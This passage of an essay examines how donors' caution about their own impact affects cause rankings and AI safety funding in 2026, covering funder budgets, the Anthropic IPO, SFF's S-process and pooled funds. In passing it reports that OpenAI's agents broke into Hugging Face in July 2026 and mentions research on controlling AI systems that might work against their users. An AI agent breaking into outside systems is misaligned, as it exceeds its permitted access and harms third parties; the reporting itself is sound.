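In the second case, Risky guarantees the charity $40, while Safe leaves it with either $15 or $55. Someone who wants to protect the charity from a bad result would switch to Risky, and only someone who wants to protect her own impact would stay with Safe. Participants couldn't keep the money, so they wouldn't need an excuse not to give. Using a single charity would rule out a taste for variety as an explanation, and using a public coin toss would rule out distrust of estimates.

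Some participants might choose Safe both times because they ignored their partner, as people in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments ignored their other gambles. The researcher could show them the totals and let them choose again. People who had overlooked their partner would probably switch, while those who cared about the difference they made themselves would have no reason to. Pairs of cautious participants could then make both choices at the same time, which would show how often they settle for $30 when they could have guaranteed $40.

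### How caution changes the ranking of causes

A donor can ask how much of this caution it would take to change her choice, even if she doesn't know how common it is. Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) compares several causes under different kinds of caution.

Duffy models caution about one's own difference in three ways. The first, developed with Hayley Clatterbuck, applies Buchak's theory to the difference a grant makes, ranking the possible differences from worst to best. The second gives extra weight to harmful effects according to the size of the harm. Both count work on extinction as making a difference only if it changes whether a catastrophe happens. The third counts any reduction in the probability of a catastrophe as a difference, but gives extra weight to the most pessimistic estimates of that reduction. For comparison,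 Duffy also applies Buchak's theory to the state of the world as a whole.

The table gives some of the results for $1,000, in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and a score of −3 means the grant is more than 1,000 units worse than doing nothing. The units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Grant | No caution | Own difference, ranked effects | Own difference, pessimistic about the estimates | State of the world |
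|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky work on extinction, long-lasting benefit | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer work on extinction, long-lasting benefit | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Better water for farmed shrimp (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and last columns both assume moderate caution, but their rankings are nearly opposite. Donors who are cautious about the world still rank work on extinction first, as the earlier comparison with insurance suggested. Those who are cautious about their own difference, and count only catastrophes actually averted, rank animal campaigns first and all the work on extinction last, below bednets.

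The effect of caution also depends on how a donor defines the difference she makes. If she counts lowering the chance of a catastrophe as an achievement, like the lifeguard who made swimmers safer, she will rate the safer work on extinction as highly as she would without caution. She will rate the risky work poorly because it might make a catastrophe more likely.

This caution can also change choices within a single cause. Duffy estimates that campaigning for road safety laws in poorer countries has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as bednets. Low to moderate caution about one's own impact cuts the campaign's value relative to bednets by at least half.

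A little caution is enough to change the ranking. Suppose a donor can either save 10 people for certain or take a chance of saving 1,000. A neutral donor would take the gamble if its chance of success were above 1%. Duffy finds that a donor who requires at least 3% would, on the first model, reject all the work on extinction that the report considers. A donor who values an outcome at the square root of the number of lives saved would require 10%.

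A donor would be cautious enough to require 3% if she raised every probability to the power of about 1.3, so that a 50% chance counted as 40%. The effect is much larger for tiny chances. Suppose a project has a 2 in a million chance of preventing a loss of a billion units, and a 1 in a million chance of causing one. On average it does 1,000 units of good. This donor scores it at about −1,280, because she gives the chance of harm slightly more than its full weight and the chance of success only about a sixtieth of its own.

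On average, Exley's students valued a 50% chance of a payment to the Red Cross at about half the payment, so they seem less cautious than this. But people's choices about even odds and small sums are a poor guide to how they would treat one chance in a million.

The rankings also depend on uncertain inputs. If the benefits of preventing extinction last only 100 to 1,000 years, the risky work is about as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns even for a risk-neutral donor. The high scores for animal campaigns rely on Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens and shrimp can suffer. Duffy calls the models works in progress and says many of the inputs are guesses.

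Duffy also considers only small, one-time gifts, and leaves out spreading money across causes and the fall in a charity's effectiveness as it receives more. The analysis therefore covers what one cautious donor would choose, but not what many such donors would achieve together. The projects to prevent extinction are generic rather than specific to AI, and are modelled with inputs from 2023. A donor choosing an AI safety grant in 2026 would need current estimates of how likely it is to help, how likely it is to backfire and whether someone else would fund it anyway.

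## AI safety funding in 2026

Rio and Renzo get the worse result because they choose separately, dislike risk to their own impact, and could have made risky grants that don't fail together. AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing disasters, is a natural place to look for real donors in their position. Most grants in the field will probably change nothing, but one that helped prevent a catastrophe would do enormous good.

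Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen funders, including Manifund itself, and estimates what each would give that year. Many of the estimates are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
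| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | Not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, and now also for Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
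| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant round for several funders | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | Not listed | $10m |
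| Manifund | Platform where people post projects for donors to fund | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

The last column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the total for 2025. Some money is counted twice, since Coefficient funds BlueDot, for example. Other figures are closer to goals than to records of spending. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising its AI grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

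Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. Its public database showed about $287 million of relevant grants for 2026 by mid-October. Three large commitments announced elsewhere bring the total to about $527 million, although one is spread over two years. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, roughly half of that was for the health charities that GiveWell recommends. Together with the $1 billion for catastrophic risks, that would leave nothing for farm animals, which Coefficient also funds, so at least one of these figures must be rounded or cover more than a year.

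### One fortune behind several names

Coefficient supplies about 54% of the money listed for 2026, down from 72% in 2025. A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the funders' shares. For the thirteen funders, one divided by that sum is about three, which means the funding is about as concentrated as if three funders gave equal amounts.

Even that overstates how many separate fortunes there are. Moskovitz paid $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round for 2026, and Tallinn paid the rest. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. But not all of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put Coefficient's giving that year at over $1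 billion across all causes, so other donors supplied up to a fifth of it. Moskovitz and Tuna would account for about 45% of the $1.85 billion if other donors also supplied a fifth of Coefficient's AI money, and about 56% if they supplied none.

A funder of this size can avoid Rio and Renzo's problem even if it is cautious about its own impact, because it can apply that caution to the combined impact of all its grants. In 2025 Coefficient made 232 grants in this area. Suppose it faced the choice in the running example 232 times, with independent long shots, and scored the result as the square root of the total difference it made. Funding only long shots would score about 19.7 on average, even with a 10% chance that all of them failed, while funding only safe grants would score about 15.2.

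This depends on Coefficient judging its grants together. If each staff member wants her own grants to succeed, she could act like Rio on a smaller scale. The published figures don't show whether that happens.

Grantmakers who control their own budgets within a larger system most resemble separate small donors. SFF gives about 40 such people a combined $20 million, roughly 1% of the listed total, to grant as they see fit. Manifund has similar "regrantors". If difference-making risk aversion were common among such grantmakers, it could deprive many small projects of funding, but it would affect a small part of the field's money.

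### Donors who owe their wealth to AI

Many more donors may be coming. In the interview with Smith, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if new donors spent as fast as someone else had modelled. TNW reports this as Berger's own expectation. The model, from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026), includes the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, and the wealth that Anthropic's founders and employees are likely to give away. These assets total about $370 billion, so spending a tenth of them each year would come to $37 billion. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 60% of them, so the money would not all come from many separate donors.

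Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion at that price. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them.

The company and its staff may give more. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying estimates by TechCrunch, describes three sources:

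- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company's shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share.
- Employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion.
- Anthropic has promised to add three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for one for newer employees. This could come to about $53 billion.

Only some of this money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. But TechCrunch's interviews suggested that money from the donations would probably go to groups connected with AI safety research and effective altruism.

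How much all these donors can give depends heavily on Anthropic's share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Five days later they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). The founders' pledges were worth about $150 billion at the opening price and about $102 billion at the low. The difference is 26 times what Manifund expected all thirteen funders to give in 2026.

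The Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive to the share price. Its stake may grow from 5% to 7% if the company's value rises to more than 50% above the offer price. A rise of just over 50% could therefore increase the fund's value by about 110%.

TNW argues that scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. If a serious accident made AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. But shares could also fall because AI turned out to be less powerful than investors had hoped, and then there might be less to check. If shares rise because AI is advancing quickly, the money arrives when the danger is greatest. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the research group invests part of its savings in AI and semiconductor stocks for a similar reason. It expects gains on them to increase its capacity when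 its work matters most.

When donors' wealth depends on the same company's valuation, their budgets rise and fall together. In a good year, a donor who expects a charity to be short of money may find that hundreds of colleagues have filled the gap. In a bad year, a project that needs several funders may lose them all at once. But the shared valuation doesn't make the donors' grants succeed or fail together. Two Anthropic employees may fund work based on unrelated theories of how AI could go wrong, while grants funded with Anthropic and Facebook shares may depend on the same theory.

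It is uncertain how independently these people will choose their grants. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and KSL reports that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. If each then picked her own grants, AI safety funding would look much more like the earlier example with a thousand donors. But a new donor may well follow an adviser. Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year, and Coefficient is expanding its advisory work. If many donors take the same advice, they will avoid duplicating one another's grants but share the adviser's mistakes.

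### Crowded charities and unfunded projects

Several large funders already support the same established groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the group's main supporters in 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, lists donations from the same three funders. In October 2026, Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient and $451,000 from SFF. Since 2022, Coefficient has supplied about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount.

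Epoch's list does not show whether SFF's $451,000 added to Epoch's income or led Coefficient to reduce its own grant by that amount, freeing the money for its next-best project.

Newer projects have fewer places to apply. Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. (Coefficient also invites applications for particular kinds of work, and in September it called for founders of new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million.)

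A new initiative called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a share of $1 million and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding those 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than a thousandth of the money on Manifund's list. Some may since have found money elsewhere, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai.

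A gap in small grants also closed quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year to individuals and new projects, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot had meanwhile begun making grants in large numbers, and by November it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total.

### Why overlap isn't evidence of caution

Funders may concentrate on the same groups for reasons other than risk aversion about their own impact. They may have read the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, or the groups may still have good uses for more money. Funders may also not want a group to depend on a single backer. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents FAR.AI's variety of funders as a way to protect its independence and survive changes in the funding environment.

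A shortage of staff could also explain a preference for large grants. Manifund counts about 75 people working on AI safety at Coefficient (about $13 million of expected giving per person), three at the OpenAI Foundation (about $83 million) and one at the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (about $40 million). A grant the size of Epoch's would pay for 750 grants of $30,000, but somebody would have to assess each one, so even a funder who didn't mind risk might prefer the large grant.

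A grant to an established group is not necessarily safe either. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Redwood will almost certainly produce research with the money, but that research is far less certain to prevent a catastrophe. A donor who counted only prevented catastrophes and wanted to be sure of making a difference would buy bednets, as Evie does, rather than fund Redwood or a new rival. The established group is the safe choice only if the donor also counts papers, trained researchers or smaller improvements in safety as making a difference.

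Overlap in what donors fund may even be slight evidence against risk aversion about their own impact, because a donor who strongly wants to make a difference herself has reason to avoid a charity that a much larger funder would support anyway.

Better evidence would come from a funder that had already set the money aside, rated a risky project above a safe one on expected value, and still chose the safe one. If the same funder was glad to see somebody else take on the risky project, it probably didn't think the project was bad. Even then, the funder might have been protecting its reputation.

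Funders' statements about their own choices suggest otherwise. Berger told Smith that Coefficient went into AI safety a decade ago because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This reasoning is close to Evie's but led to the opposite conclusion. Berger also said that seeming weird has a downside, but that philanthropy should back well-argued causes that lack majority support. These statements are about choosing a field, though. A funder that is bold in choosing a field could still be cautious about which groups to support within it.

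### Whether the grants would fail together

Grants to different groups can depend on the same assumptions about AI. No grant prevents a catastrophe if advanced AI would never have caused one. Even if it would have, research may not help unless AI companies act on it.

These two ways of failing have different consequences. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe without any safety work. If it would, there is a 50% chance that companies will act on outside research, and research grants help only in that case. All the research grants then fail together 75% of the time. In two-thirds of those cases, the world was never in danger, so the donors wasted their money but no catastrophe followed.

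A donor who is cautious about the total should worry much more about the other 25% of cases, where the danger is real and no research grant helps. She could reduce that share by funding work that doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation. For example, if legal limits on AI would prevent the catastrophe in half of the cases where companies ignore researchers, funding both kinds of work would cut the 25% to 12.5%. A donor who is cautious about her own difference has no reason to distinguish the two kinds of failure, since she achieves nothing in either.

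The field does fund work that rests on different assumptions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. Such work depends on companies letting outsiders in. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which would constrain companies whether or not they cooperated. Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis supports governance and international cooperation in Europe and Asia. The OpenAI Foundation's plans include defences against biological and cyber attacks, which could be useful even if AI systems never acted against anyone's wishes.

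The funders overlap more in who judges their grants than in which projects they fund. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh advises that fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. People who work together can still disagree, but their mistakes are less likely to be independent.

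The field's grants probably fall somewhere between long shots that succeed or fail independently and long shots that all depend on the same condition. A closer estimate would require sorting grants by what must be true for them to help. Manifund's Trace database, which covers more than 4,900 AI safety grants, would be a good place to start.

### How the S-process divides money

SFF decides its main grants through the S-process, which is meant to combine the judgement of several evaluators without requiring them to agree. Lightcone Commons is building a similar system.

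Each evaluator first estimates a marginal value function for each project, which gives the value of the next dollar depending on how much the project has already received. This value usually falls as the project gets more money, because the most urgent needs come first. The system then simulates the evaluators taking turns giving small sums. Each gives to the project where she thinks the money would do the most good, counting what the others have already given. Evaluators can discuss the results and change their estimates. The funders decide how much weight to give each evaluator and make the final decision.

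Suppose Asha and Ben are now evaluators with $300,000 each to allocate, in steps of $100,000. They value each successive step as follows.

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha: established lab | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Asha: new team | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Asha: long shot | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: established lab | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben: new team | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben: long shot | 12 | 8 | 5 |

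If Asha and Ben decided without knowing about each other, Asha would give $200,000 to the lab and $100,000 to the new team. Ben would give $200,000 to the long shot and $100,000 to the lab. The lab would get $300,000, although neither donor thinks its third $100,000 is the best use of the money.

If Asha and Ben take turns giving $100,000, with Asha going first, she gives her first two payments to the lab and he gives his first two to the long shot. Asha then values the new team at 6 and a third payment to the lab at 4, so she chooses the new team. Ben values a third payment to the long shot at 5 and to the lab at 3, so he chooses the long shot. The lab gets $200,000, the new team $100,000 and the long shot $300,000.

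Taking turns has moved $100,000 from the crowded lab to the long shot, simply because Ben could see what Asha had done. It also lets one enthusiast support a project that a colleague thinks almost worthless. If they had averaged their scores instead, the long shot would have received only $200,000. (SFF's 2026 round made some use of averages, to judge by the name of its "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which accounted for $10.4 million.)

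The S-process therefore handles uncertainty about other funders well, at least those in the same round. But it can't remove an evaluator's caution about the risk of making no difference. If Ben entered a low value for the long shot because he wanted to be sure of having helped, the system would treat that value like any other. The S-process may still make such caution less tempting, because evaluators estimate what a project would do with the money, and the money isn't theirs.

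Letting one enthusiast fund a project also risks the unilateralist's curse. SFF had twelve evaluators in 2026, divided among three tracks. If all twelve considered a project with a true value of −1, there would be an 87% chance under Bostrom and colleagues' model that at least one of them thought it good. Discussion should lower that chance, since an enthusiast can hear why the other eleven disagree.

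SFF added another check in 2026 by asking nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms were in dispute. The organisations can support a grant, oppose it or abstain, but they can't block it. If nine reviewers with the same random errors each had a veto, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would block a good project with a value of 1.

SFF recommended $63 million in the round after estimating $14 million to $28 million. The company that runs its rounds declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended, and the company's chief executive acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delays. SFF withdrew another recommendation after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements. A project can therefore convince its evaluators and still lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its expected value.

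### Grants made before the round

SFF's Speculation Grants offer a faster route for projects that can't wait for a long funding round. Around 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve grants from a budget of about $400,000 to $500,000. A project that receives a grant is guaranteed a place in the next S-process round.

Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement, in which invited "direct grantors" make immediate grants on their own authority. If a direct grantor gives a project $50,000 and the next round allocates the project $200,000, $50,000 of that goes back to her budget and the project receives the other $150,000. If the round allocates nothing, she has $50,000 less to grant in future.

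A direct grantor is protected from some of the risk of a long shot because the round's evaluators usually judge the project before anyone knows whether it has worked, so she can get her budget back even if it later fails. But she now has a reason to predict what the evaluators will like. To preserve her budget, she may avoid odd projects that she alone believes in, which are the ones where an independent decision is most useful.

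Both systems are also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, and the speed of the grants leaves little time to ask why nobody else has funded a project.

### Money that depends on other people's money

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. Like the conditional pledges described earlier, this offer addresses uncertainty about what others will do.

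At the launch in July 2026, the other funders' tentative offers added up to at least $14.3 million. The largest was about $5 million from Moskovitz. Without it, the others would have reached only $9.3 million, counting two anonymous offers at their stated minimums, so his withdrawal would have cost the round $15 million, including Tallinn's $10 million. No other single offer was large enough to have this effect. The $15 million overstates Moskovitz's effect on the field, since Tallinn could have spent his share through SFF or elsewhere.

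By November, Lightcone Commons expected the first round to distribute about $45 million, so the condition probably no longer mattered. Lightcone Commons had not yet published the results.

Such a condition makes one donor's gift decisive near the threshold but has no effect once others have passed it. Tallinn has used a more gradual method for a prize meant to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security. He will contribute at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. A $1 million gift therefore adds $1.5 million to the prize whether or not others give, until the gifts he matches total $10 million. A donor who is risk-averse about her own impact should find this more attractive than a threshold her gift might miss, though here too Tallinn might otherwise have spent his money on something equally good.

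Neither method makes the funded work less risky or helps donors judge whether it is harmful. A matching offer may even draw money to a bad project if donors take the offer as a sign that somebody has checked the project.

### Pooled funds

Astralis goes further by having donors hand over the decision. Its main fund, Shared Horizons, combines money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. Astralis had raised or directed more than $60 million in 2026 by August, and aimed for about $100 million. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, so its budget depends less directly on AI valuations.

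Donors who pool their money can't accidentally duplicate one another's grants, and one team can choose long shots that depend on different assumptions. The team still has to guess what Coefficient and other outside funders will do. Pooling makes a cautious donor more willing to take risks only if she counts the group's results, or her share of them, as her own, as with the pool of 100 long shots.

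One careful team is less likely to fund a harmful project than a dozen donors who can each say yes. If the team misjudges the project with a value of −1 as often as a single evaluator would, it funds the project 16% of the time, whereas at least one of twelve people deciding separately would fund it 87% of the time. But a good project that the team turns down gets nothing from any donor in the pool, and some good projects may never reach the team because Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests.
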